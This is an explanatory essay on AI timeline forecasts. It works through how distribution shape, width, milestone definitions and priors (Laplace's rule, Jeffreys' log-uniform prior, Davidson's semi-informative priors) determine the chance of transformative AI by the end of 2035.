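# Wide AI timeline forecasts: late medians and the chance of transformative AI by 2035

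## What a timeline forecast states, and the question about its early years

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of capability or have some very large effect on the world. What is being forecast has several names, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares this change to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

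Forecasts of this kind range from a few years to more than a century. Ege Erdil, who worked on forecasting at the research group Epoch AI, is towards the slow end among people who study the question closely. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and about a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

The first number is the one that people repeat. In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Erdil when he expected an AI that could take over any remote job, and Erdil answered "around 2045". Patel's page introduces the episode with the phrase "2045+ timelines" and heads its first chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades". That heading has some basis. A month earlier, in a podcast conversation with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, Erdil had said about 30 years. But the heading leaves out that Erdil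 thought the chance of full remote-work automation by 2035 was close to one in three.

There is no contradiction between the two figures.

### The parts of a distribution

A careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the possible arrival dates instead of picking one year, and puts some of it on "never" if they think that possible. The result is a timeline distribution. The cumulative probability for a date is the chance of arrival by then. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date at which it reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, so even a forecaster with sound judgement should expect the event to fall outside the interval one time in five.

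Here are two invented forecasts, both counted from the end of 2026 and both with a median at the end of 2045.

| Arrival in | Forecast A | A, running total | Forecast B | B, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 5% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 2036–2045 | 45% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2046–2055 | 40% | 90% | 12% | 62% |
| 2056–2075 | 8% | 98% | 13% | 75% |
| After 2075, or never | 2% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

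A and B have the same median, 2045, but the left tail, the part of the distribution that covers arrival by the end of 2035, is six times as large in B as in A. If the probability is spread evenly within each row, A's 80% interval runs from 2037 to 2055, while B's begins around the end of 2029 and ends somewhere after 2075.

The mode is the single most likely year. In A, it falls between 2036 and 2045, where each year has a 4.5% chance. In B, the most likely years are the earliest, at about 3.3% each, even though the event has a 70% chance of coming after 2035. This is because B is right-skewed, with much of its probability spread thinly over a long stretch of late dates, which makes its median later than its mode.

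Real forecasts tend to look more like B. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people with short timelines. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. Some say the world could change within a few years, while others say ten or twenty years is more likely, and both are right on Ord's own distribution.

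The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before that year. In forecast A the hazard rate averages about 0.6% a year until the end of 2035 and then a little over 6% a year for the next decade. In forecast B it averages just under 4% a year in the first period and just over 3% in the second. So only a person who holds A has to explain why the yearly chance of arrival becomes ten times as high from about 2036.

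A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions, one for each model or expert that might be right. Someone who finds A and B equally credible should put the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 at 17.5%, and their median is still 2045. Ord thinks a reasonable choice is a mixture of three well-known 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy.

Those three forecasts come from *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue hosted by Habryka, who warns in it that the graphs are very rough and not robust in the left and right tails. The early years at issue here are in the left tail. A stated 10% or 30% for those years may be the product of long thought, or it may just be a result of drawing a curve through a median the forecaster cared about more.

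### What the forecasters are dating

Forecasts can also differ because they concern different events. Erdil's milestone is AI capable of doing all the work people could in principle do remotely. The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at short-range prediction) answers a question with more parts, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out in full. Other milestones concern the economy or physical industry.

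| Milestone | What has to be true | What makes it stricter or looser |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of fully remote work (Habryka; Erdil) | AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023; in Erdil's version, all remote work | Needs no robots, and in the 2023 wording employers need not have replaced anybody yet |
| LEAP panel's AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | High bar for quality, a cap on cost, and more than half the panel must agree that it exists; but a tenth of the tasks may remain |
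| Transformative AI (Ord) | AI could take over the world if it were misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Needs an effect on the world as well as a capability, though not the automation of every job |
| Fast growth (Erdil and Barnett) | US or world output grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years running | Needs wide deployment, investment and time for the statistics to show it |
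| Thousandfold energy use (Habryka) | Humanity or its descendants use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023 | Needs a vast physical build-out after the AI exists |

The rows run very roughly from looser to stricter, but not every pair has a clear order. An AI might be able to overpower humanity while still failing at some unusual remote tasks. When Kokotajlo ordered some of these events in the comments on *AI Timelines*, he expected that remote tasks would become automatable first, then AI would be able to overpower humanity, then nearly all tasks would become automatable, and only later would they actually be automated. He expected the first three within the same year. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics would expect much longer gaps between them.

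If one milestone cannot happen without another, it cannot be more likely than the other to have happened by any given date. Its whole probability curve therefore lies at or below the other's, in the early years as well as at the median. In Erdil and Barnett, for example, Barnett put his median for the relevant capabilities at 10 to 15 years, perhaps less. He was only 70% to 80% sure that such capabilities would lead to growth of 30% a year, so his median for that growth was 20 years or slightly more.

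If the capability has a 75% chance of leading to explosive growth, and any such growth starts immediately, then the chance of explosive growth by any date is three quarters of the chance of the capability by that date. It reaches 50% only when the chance of the capability reaches 67%, and it never exceeds 75%. A forecaster who gives the capability a 12% chance by 2035 would give explosive growth a 9% chance. With the same view of AI research, their forecast can be above or below 10% depending on which event they forecast.

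How far the curve moves depends on what the forecaster expects to happen after the AI exists. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil's median for remote work was 40 years away, and his median for thousandfold energy use was the year 2177, more than a century later. For Kokotajlo, the same two milestones were about four years apart. Commenters on *AI Timelines* argued over which gap was more reasonable. One of them gave less than a 0.1% chance of a thousandfold increase within 10 to 20 years, because world energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years, and the ten doublings required would take two centuries at that pace. Others replied that past doubling times are no guide to an economy run by vastly superhuman intelligences. I think both sides have a point, and the energy question is a poor measure of when AI arrives because the answer depends mostly on industrial growth afterwards.

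In a note to its forecast, Open Philanthropy explained that it saw a decent chance that AI developments within the period would more or less lock in an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though it did not necessarily expect the impact itself to occur by then. It compared this to the industrial revolution in 1810, which may already have been bound to change the world, though most of the change came later. A forecaster who dates the lock-in will name an earlier year than one who dates the change itself.

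Logic does not explain every gap between milestones, however. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organisation, describes a 2023 survey that asked published AI researchers nearly the same question in two ways, and the change of wording moved their answers by decades. The researchers gave a median of 2047 for when AI could accomplish every task better or more cheaply than humans, but only a 20% chance that AI could automate all occupations by 2079. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so a difference of this size is hard to defend. Perhaps respondents imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, for reasons unrelated to ability, or perhaps they did not consider the questions carefully.

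A definition can be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. The definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotic abilities, which 80,000 Hours considers too demanding for a question about remote work or research. But it leaves out the ability to pursue long projects, so a system might satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. One way to avoid mismatched definitions is to compare only forecasts with similar milestones. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual researchers' forecasts change, uses the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Its requirement of "most" is much easier to meet than Erdil's requirement of "all".

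### Ten percent by the end of 2035

The question about a forecast's early years is whether it gives at least a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2035. A forecast that gives a lower chance has a narrow left tail, whatever its median. An 80% interval starts at the 10% point, so a published forecast meets this threshold if its 80% interval starts no later than the end of 2035. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, so it meets the threshold easily.

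This report counts years from the end of 2026, so a median at the end of 2045 is 19 years away and the end of 2035 is nine years away. Older forecasts need a correction, because some of their probability was on years that have since passed without transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gave a 30% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2035, including a 2% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2026. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026, 28 points remain out of 98, or about 29%. The correction is slight here, but it would matter for a forecast with much of its probability on 2025 and 2026. It also accounts only for the passage of time. What forecasters have learned about AI since then may change the number much more, in either direction.

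The choice of ten percent goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He claimed only "moderate robustness" for that figure, and high robustness for a figure of at least 1%. A later Open Philanthropy report used 2036 as its target year so that readers could compare its result with his. In 2021, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gave a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thus gave the first 15 years more than a 10% chance even though his median was almost four decades away.

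Ten percent by the mid-2030s is a convenient line with some precedent, not a natural threshold. Nobody derived it from a theory of how much risk a society should ignore, and the right level would depend on the stakes and how burdensome the precautions are. Forecasters at 9% and 11% hardly disagree, and a small change in the milestone could reverse their order. Two forecasters with the same median of 2045 still disagree meaningfully if one gives a 2% chance by the mid-2030s and the other gives 30%.

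## How the shape of a forecast sets the chance by 2035

A forecast with a median at the end of 2045 could put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 anywhere from zero to 50%. In practice, forecasters tend to use one of a few standard shapes, or draw a curve that resembles one. Each shape gives a specific chance by 2035 once the forecaster has chosen its width.

### Log-normal forecasts

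Many people think about delays in ratios. A project might take twice as long as they expect, or half as long. A log-normal distribution makes "at least twice the median" exactly as likely as "at most half the median". The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the median, and sigma measures the width of that curve. If the median is m years, the chance of arrival within t years is

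P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where T is the waiting time, ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With t = 9 and m = 19, ln(9/19) is −0.747. At a sigma of 1 the chance by the end of 2035 is therefore Φ(−0.747), or 23%.

The true wait has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of e^σ of the median, in either direction. If sigma is 1, that factor is 2.7, so the wait is probably between 7 and 52 years. If sigma is 0.5, the factor is 1.65, the range narrows to 12 to 31 years, and the chance of transformative AI by 2035 falls to 7%. If sigma is 1.5, the chance rises to 31%.

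The chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 is 10% when sigma is 0.58. A forecaster with that sigma is 80% sure that it will arrive between the end of 2035 and early 2067. A log-normal forecaster with the same median who puts the chance below 10% has to be more confident than that, even though a 31-year interval would already strike most people as a modest claim.

The yearly chance in a log-normal forecast, called the hazard rate, climbs quickly to a maximum and then declines. Minitab's *Uses of the lognormal distribution to model reliability data*, a help page for statistical software, describes the same pattern in the risk of failure for components, whose lifetimes engineers model with this distribution. With a median of 19 years and a sigma of 1, the hazard rate is about 0.5% a year at the end of 2027, peaks at 4.4% in the late 2030s, and falls to 2.7% after 60 years. The decline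 makes sense for a forecaster who does not know how hard the problem is, because a long wait is evidence that it is very hard.

### Other common shapes

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to each doubling of the waiting time between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. It appeals to people who claim to know almost nothing about the length of the wait. The chance within t years is ln(t/a) / ln(b/a), and the median is the square root of a × b, so a 19-year median requires limits whose product is 361. With limits of 1 and 361 years, the chance by 2035 (t = 9) is ln 9 / ln 361, or 37%. With limits of 5 and 72 years, it is 22%.

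With a constant hazard rate, the chance of transformative AI within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median number of years until it arrives. Here t is 9 and m is 19, so the chance by 2035 is 28%, and the yearly chance is about 3.6%.

A uniform distribution gives every year the same probability until a final date. With a median of 19 years, it ends after 38 years, at the end of 2064, and the chance by 2035 is 9/38, or 24%.

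A normal distribution is a bell curve in plain years. It gives a chance by 2035 of Φ((9 − 19)/s), where s is the standard deviation, and this reaches 10% when s is 10/1.28, or about 7.8 years. A forecaster with that curve is 80% sure the event will happen between the end of 2035 and the end of 2055. A much wider normal distribution makes little sense for this purpose. If s is 15 years, the curve gives a 25% chance by 2035, but 10 of those 25 percentage points fall before the end of 2026, a period in which the event has already failed to happen.

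| Shape (median 19 years) | Chance by end of 2035 | 80% interval, years from end of 2026 | Chance after early 2067 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, sigma 0.5 | 7% | 10 to 36 | 7% |
| Log-normal, sigma 0.58 | 10% | 9 to 40 | 10% |
| Log-normal, sigma 1 | 23% | 5 to 68 | 23% |
| Log-normal, sigma 1.5 | 31% | 3 to 130 | 31% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 361 years | 37% | 2 to 200 | 37% |
| Log-uniform, 5 to 72 years | 22% | 7 to 55 | 22% |
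| Constant hazard | 28% | 3 to 63 | 23% |
| Uniform over 38 years | 24% | 4 to 34 | 0% |
| Normal, standard deviation 7.8 years | 10% | 9 to 29 | under 1% |

Doubt about the width raises the chance by 2035. Suppose a forecaster is fairly confident in the log-normal distribution with a sigma of 0.5 but thinks the one with a sigma of 1.5 might be right. Any mixture of the two still has a median of 19 years, and its chance by 2035 is the weighted average of 7% and 31%. A weight of 14% on the wider distribution is enough to bring that chance above 10%.

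### Why a narrow left tail usually needs a narrow right tail

In both the log-normal and log-uniform rows of the table, the second and last columns match. This holds for any forecast that is symmetric in log time, meaning that, for every k, a wait of at least k times the median is as likely as a wait of at most 1/k of the median.

If a forecast is symmetric in log time and its median wait is 19 years from the end of 2026, a wait shorter than 9 years is as likely as one longer than 40.1 years, because 9 is the median divided by 2.11 and 40.1 is the median multiplied by 2.11. A wait of 40.1 years ends in early 2067. A forecaster with this distribution can therefore give less than 10% by 2035 only by giving a total of less than 10% to all dates after early 2067.

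If a sceptic's median is 2045 and their distribution has this symmetry, they can have a narrow left tail only if they are more than 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive within about 40 years. That is awkward, because someone who doubts that AI will transform the world by 2035 may also doubt that current methods will ever get there, and may think the field could stall for half a century.

The log-uniform case shows how strong the requirement is. Setting ln(9/a) / ln(361/a²) equal to 0.1 gives a lower limit of 7.5 years and an upper limit of 48 years. The forecaster must treat arrival before mid-2034 as impossible, then raise the hazard rate abruptly from zero to about 7% a year. It is hard to imagine evidence that would support such a jump.

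Symmetry in plain years is an even stricter condition. A normal distribution with its median at the end of 2045 gives the same probability to arrival by the end of 2035 as to arrival after 2055, so less than 10% by 2035 requires less than 10% after 2055.

Some people give a non-negligible probability to "never". *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum post, suggests treating this as probability at an infinite waiting time. The average waiting time is then infinite or undefined, but the median is still finite as long as "never" has less than half the total probability. The forecast can't be exactly symmetric in log time, because a 25% chance of "never", for example, would have to be matched by a 25% chance of "immediately", which nobody has a reason to assign.

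Assigning some probability to "never" can raise or lower the chance of transformative AI by 2035, depending on what the forecaster keeps fixed. A log-normal forecast with a sigma of 0.5 and a median of 2045, 19 years away, gives a 7% chance by 2035. If the forecaster moves 25% of the probability to "never" but keeps the overall median at 2045, two-thirds of the remaining probability must fall by that year. The median for the case in which AI does arrive then drops from 19 years to 15.3, and the chance by 2035 rises to 11%. If the forecaster instead keeps that median at 19 years, the chance by 2035 falls to 5% and the overall median becomes about 2050.

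The symmetry result does not hold for a forecast that is narrow on the left and wide on the right in log time. The simplest way to get this shape is to add a minimum delay. Suppose transformative AI cannot arrive for six years, and the wait after that is log-normal with a median of 13 years and a sigma of 1. The overall median is still 19 years, but the chance of arrival by 2035 is Φ(ln(3/13)), or 7%, while the chance of arrival after early 2067 is 17%. If the delay is five years and the overall median stays the same, the chance by 2035 rises to 10.5%. To hold such a forecast, a person needs specific knowledge about the near future, such as a necessary step that cannot be finished before a certain date, because general doubt about AI widens both sides.

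### Several stages in sequence

A forecast also gives a lower early chance if it assumes that several things must happen one after another. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a forecasting model in which AI progress depends on accumulating fundamental insights, which let systems do more without using more resources. If transformative AI needs several such insights and each builds on the one before, it is very unlikely to arrive in the first few years, because every insight would have to come quickly.

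The simplest version has k stages with the same average length, each with its own constant hazard rate λ. The chance that all of them finish within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2 + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

For four stages, a 19-year median requires 19λ = 3.672, so 9λ is 1.739. Then e^(−1.739) is 0.1756 and the bracketed sum is 1 + 1.739 + 1.513 + 0.877 = 5.129. Their product is 0.901, so the chance by the end of 2035 is 9.9%.

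| Stages still to come | Average length of each | Chance by end of 2035 | Chance after early 2067 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 years | 28% | 23% |
| 2 | 11 years | 19% | 13% |
| 3 | 7 years | 13.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 5 years | 9.9% | 5% |

In the four-stage forecast, the hazard rate starts near zero and rises to 3.3% a year at the end of 2035 and 8% a year by the end of 2045. The four stages therefore give a reason for the yearly chance to rise. But the forecast doesn't support a sceptic who doubts that transformative AI will arrive by the 2060s, because its right tail shrinks even faster than its left. It implies 95% confidence of arrival by early 2067.

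The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the average length of a stage. If they are instead sure that there are four stages but give equal weight to average lengths of 2.7, 5.4 and 10.7 years, the median stays at 19 years and the chance by 2035 rises to about 18%, close to the figure for two stages of known average length. The chance rises because the stages now tend to be fast or slow together, so an early finish depends much less on separate luck in each of the four. Much the same happens if one stage is far longer than the rest, because the forecast then behaves almost like one with a single stage. The arithmetic does not show whether AI has stages of this kind ahead of it.

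### Which family of distributions to use

The online forum thread *What’s a good probability distribution family (e.g. “log-normal”) to use for AGI* asked this of people who make such forecasts. One contributor called the log-normal "a good first guess" but thought its tails too small at both ends, and listed several alternatives. The Erlang distribution describes equal stages in sequence, the Fréchet describes the largest of a great many random draws, and the log-logistic looks like the log-normal but has heavier tails. Elsewhere in the thread, people proposed a mixture of log-normals or pointed to the gamma distribution, which generalises the Erlang by allowing the number of stages not to be a whole number.

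The complaint about thin tails is correct, but it makes little difference to the chance by 2035, because nine years is not far into the tail when the median is 19 years. In a log-logistic forecast, the chance within t years is 1 / (1 + (m/t)^β), where m is the median and a smaller β means a wider distribution. A fair comparison uses a log-normal and a log-logistic with the same median and the same middle half. At a log-normal sigma of 1, β is 1.63 and both give 23% by 2035. They differ more in the first three years, with 3.2% for the log-normal and 4.7% for the log-logistic. At a sigma of 0.5, the log-normal gives 7% by 2035 and the log-logistic 8%. The log-logistic's chance for the first three years is then about twenty times the log-normal's, but both are small, at 0.24% and 0.01%. The width matters far more than the choice between these two families, since reducing sigma from 1 to 0.5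 lowers the chance by 2035 from 23% to 7% or 8%.

The contributor who made the complaint also guessed that the best possible forecast, built up from causes such as hardware and economics, would beat a simple formula by only one or two bits. Each bit doubles the probability given to what actually happens, so even a one-bit improvement, which may be small as a score, can be the difference between 7% and 14%.

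Another person in the thread wanted a much steeper curve, with 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. They argued that computing power grows exponentially and that the risk of AGI arriving is proportional to it, with an unknown coefficient, so near-certainty comes only a few years after the cumulative chance reaches 50%. This is the thread's most direct argument for a narrow forecast. In the running example, where the median is 19 years, if the hazard rate doubles every two years, the chance by the end of 2035 is 2% and the 80% interval runs from mid-2040 to mid-2049.

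A reply in the thread objected that nobody knows the growth rate well, so the forecast should be a mixture of many such curves, and 99% by 2040 would then be very unlikely. Uncertainty about the coefficient matters at least as much. If the coefficient is equally likely to be some middle value, 30 times that value or a thirtieth of it, which is a plausible range for how much computing power AGI needs, the chance by 2035 rises from 2% to 15% with the median still at 19 years. A steeply rising hazard rate produces a narrow left tail only if the forecaster also knows roughly when the steep rise begins.

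The 2023 survey of AI researchers provides some evidence on how much the choice of distribution family affects real forecasts. Each respondent gave three points on a timeline: either the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or the probabilities for three fixed horizons. Earlier analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, but it has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot match all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the fits were very poor. In the worst cases the curve matched two points exactly and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. For one respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

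The fitting method was partly at fault, because it treated an error of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. Adamczewski tried a better measure of error and flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the aggregate of all respondents, because most of the original fits were acceptable. Adamczewski knew of no strong argument for imposing any particular family of curves. The choice hardly matters for a large survey, but it can badly distort the left tail of one person's forecast. Asking that person for their 10% date is therefore safer than inferring it from their median and a formula.

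The raw answers in that survey also show that people do not all have the same shape in mind. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. On a log scale these answers lean towards early dates, since 5 is a quarter of 20 but 50 is only two and a half times 20. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5, between one stage and two, fits them almost exactly. With a median of 19 years, it gives a 23% chance by 2035.

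The median answers to the question about automating all occupations were 40, 70 and 100 years, which are evenly spaced in years. The same proportions with a 19-year median would put the 10% point at about 11 years, so this shape has a narrow left tail. Each figure is the median answer to a separate part of the question, and perhaps no single respondent gave all three. The figures are also suspiciously round. They show at least that people do give narrow forecasts, though in this case for an event they thought was 70 years away.

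### What happens as years pass without arrival

Erdil's April 2025 forecast had a median of 20 years, which he based on trends in AI revenue rather than a constant hazard rate. A constant hazard rate with the same median gives a chance of 1 − 2^(−10/20), or 29%, within ten years, which is close to his own figure.

In the constant-hazard version, 5.7 of those 29.3 percentage points fall between April 2025 and the end of 2026. If nothing has arrived by then, 23.6 points remain out of 94.3, which gives a 25% chance by April 2035 and, by the same method, 27% by the end of 2035. The median moves to the end of 2046, because under a constant hazard it stays 20 years away for as long as nothing has arrived.

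Forecasts with other shapes change differently. The next table covers forecasts with a median at the end of 2045 and assumes that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2030.

| Shape | Chance by end of 2035, as of end of 2026 | The same chance, as of end of 2030 | Median, as of end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 28% | 17% | end of 2049 |
| Uniform over 38 years | 24% | 15% | end of 2047 |
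| Log-normal, sigma 1 | 23% | 18% | mid-2047 |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 361 years | 37% | 18% | end of 2064 |
| Four equal stages | 10% | 9% | early 2046 |

Only the log-uniform median moves by decades. Four uneventful years raise the lower limit of that distribution from 1 year to 4, which moves the median from 19 years to 38 (the square root of 4 × 361). A forecaster with this distribution treats early failure as strong evidence of a very long wait. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects a milder version of this effect in its own forecasts. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about when AI could automate coding, the group replied that it should on average, but that if timelines came to look longer, its uncertainty might grow because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail.

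The row for four stages assumes that nobody can tell how many of them are complete. If people can tell, the chance depends much more on that number than on how much time has passed. If none of the four is complete by the end of 2030, the chance by 2035 falls to under 2%, whereas if three are complete, it is 62%.

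## What to expect of an event that has never happened

The arithmetic of distribution shapes does not determine which median and width a forecaster should choose. One approach uses little more than how long people have been trying to build transformative AI without success. The result is a prior, a starting estimate that forecasters can revise using other evidence.

### Laplace's rule of succession

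The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by observations gives 100%, even after only three sunrises. The same division gives 0% for an event that has never happened, however short the record.

Laplace's answer was to assume that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that nobody knows what p is. Before any observations, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In the case of AI, p is the chance that researchers succeed in a given year. For any particular p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The chance of success next year is the average of p under those weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

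∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same answer.

In the Open Philanthropy report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual starting date for the field. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

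By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years of failure. The chance of nine more years of failure is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 79/80, which cancels to 71/80, so the chance of success by the end of 2035 is 11%. The median is 71 years away, at the end of 2097, and the 80% interval runs from 8 to 639 years. This forecast just meets the 10% threshold, although its median is half a century later than the one in the running example.

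### Why the yearly chance falls

Laplace's rule assumes that the true yearly chance never changes, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls with every failure. Suppose, in a simpler case, that the yearly chance is either 10% or 1%, and both are equally likely at the start. The forecaster's estimate is the average, 5.5%. After 20 years without success, the probability that the yearly chance is 10% has fallen to 13%, because a chance that high would probably have led to a success by then. The estimate has fallen to 2.2%, and after 50 years it is 1.1%.

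Under Laplace's rule, the hazard rate is 1.4% in 2027 and 1.25% in 2035. It falls to 0.7% if there is still no success by the end of 2097. The right tail is long because the longer the wait, the more likely very small values of p become. Laplace's rule gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 639 years, compared with 0.2% under a known constant hazard with the same 71-year median.

Uncertainty about p also raises the chance that the event happens early. Laplace's rule gives 11% by 2035, compared with 8% for a known constant hazard, because some still-plausible values of p are well above the average. A forecast with the same shape as Laplace's rule but a median 19 years away gives 32% by 2035.

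### Ignorance of the timescale

Another approach places the prior directly on the length of the wait. The statistician Harold Jeffreys argued that someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the wait should use the same distribution whether they measure it in months, years or centuries, because a change of units adds no information.

Let f(t) be the probability density for a wait of t years. Multiplying every wait by a constant c changes the density to f(t/c)/c. If the density stays the same for every c, then f(t) = f(t/c)/c, and setting t = c gives f(c) = f(1)/c. The density must be proportional to 1/t. This is the log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the wait is equally likely, because the area under 1/t between any time and twice that time is ln 2.

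There are infinitely many doublings, both towards zero and towards infinity, so the area under 1/t is infinite and no constant can scale it to 100%. A forecaster has to add a shortest and a longest possible wait, and these two limits determine the answer.

| Shortest wait | Longest wait | Chance by end of 2035 | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 years | 63% | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 100 years | 48% | 10 years |
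| 1 year | 1,000 years | 32% | 32 years |
| 1 year | 1,000,000 years | 16% | 1,000 years |
| 5 years | 1,000 years | 11% | 71 years |

The date from which the wait is measured matters just as much. Suppose a forecaster applies the log-uniform distribution to the project's total length, counted from 1956, with an upper limit of 1,000 years. Seventy years have passed, so the chance of success in the next nine is ln(79/70) / ln(1000/70), or 4.5%. The same forecaster would get 32% by applying the distribution to the wait from now, with limits of 1 and 1,000 years.

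The upper limit is unnecessary if today is a random moment in the life of the project, though it is hard to see why it should be. On that assumption, a project of total length D has a chance proportional to 1/D of being at its 70-year mark now. Multiplying this by Jeffreys' 1/D gives a density proportional to 1/D², which has a finite area beyond 70 years. The chance by the end of 2035 is then 9/79, or 11%, almost exactly Laplace's answer.

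Erdil raised a related problem in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captured most of what mattered. Habryka suggested that if the model was wrong, the date would be hugely uncertain. Erdil mostly agreed, but added that the phrase "more uncertain distribution" is meaningless until one has picked a typical timescale.

His reason was that entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, depends on the scale used to measure the wait. If the wait is between 1 and 100 years, the most spread-out distribution on a scale of years gives every year the same probability, and the chance by 2035 is 8%. On a logarithmic scale, it is log-uniform, and the chance is 48%. Either distribution could be said to express complete ignorance within those limits.

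Erdil chose a longer timescale for worlds in which more computing power is not enough. It suits a technology that seems possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build. Doubt about a model can therefore reduce the chance of early arrival. Widening a forecast reliably raises a small chance of early arrival only if the median stays the same. For example, raising the sigma of a log-normal forecast from 1 to 1.5 while moving its median from 19 years to 60 lowers the chance by 2035 from 23% to 10%.

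### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wanted a prior that used a little more knowledge than Laplace's. He imagined a person who had been isolated since 1956, receiving only a yearly report on how many resources were going into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. This person would know nothing about how AI systems worked but would have common sense and some knowledge of the history of technology.

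The method has four inputs:

- The start date is when failures begin to count as evidence.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given increase in research effort or computing power.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, with a smaller number making it fall faster.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

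1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson preferred v between 0.5 and 1. When v = 1, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is 50%, so N also indicates how long the task seemed likely to take before anyone started.

To choose N, Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble it in some way.

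| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability, with one trial a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were pursuing in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade on average | Below 1/100 |
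| Developments that transformed work and society | Two have occurred in history, and faster technological progress makes another more likely | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve an open one with a chance of about 1 in 170 each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the research-field comparison the most informative and the mathematical one the least, even though the mathematical one had the best data. He described all the arguments as fairly weak. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, which gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

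A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore tried a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He set the probability of success on the first trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it did with calendar years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so it had more than twice as many trials a year, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8%.

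In his third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. The price of computation was falling and spending was rising, so many trials would occur before 2036. This version gave a probability of 15%, assuming the largest training run by 2036 was equally likely to cost $100 million or $100 billion.

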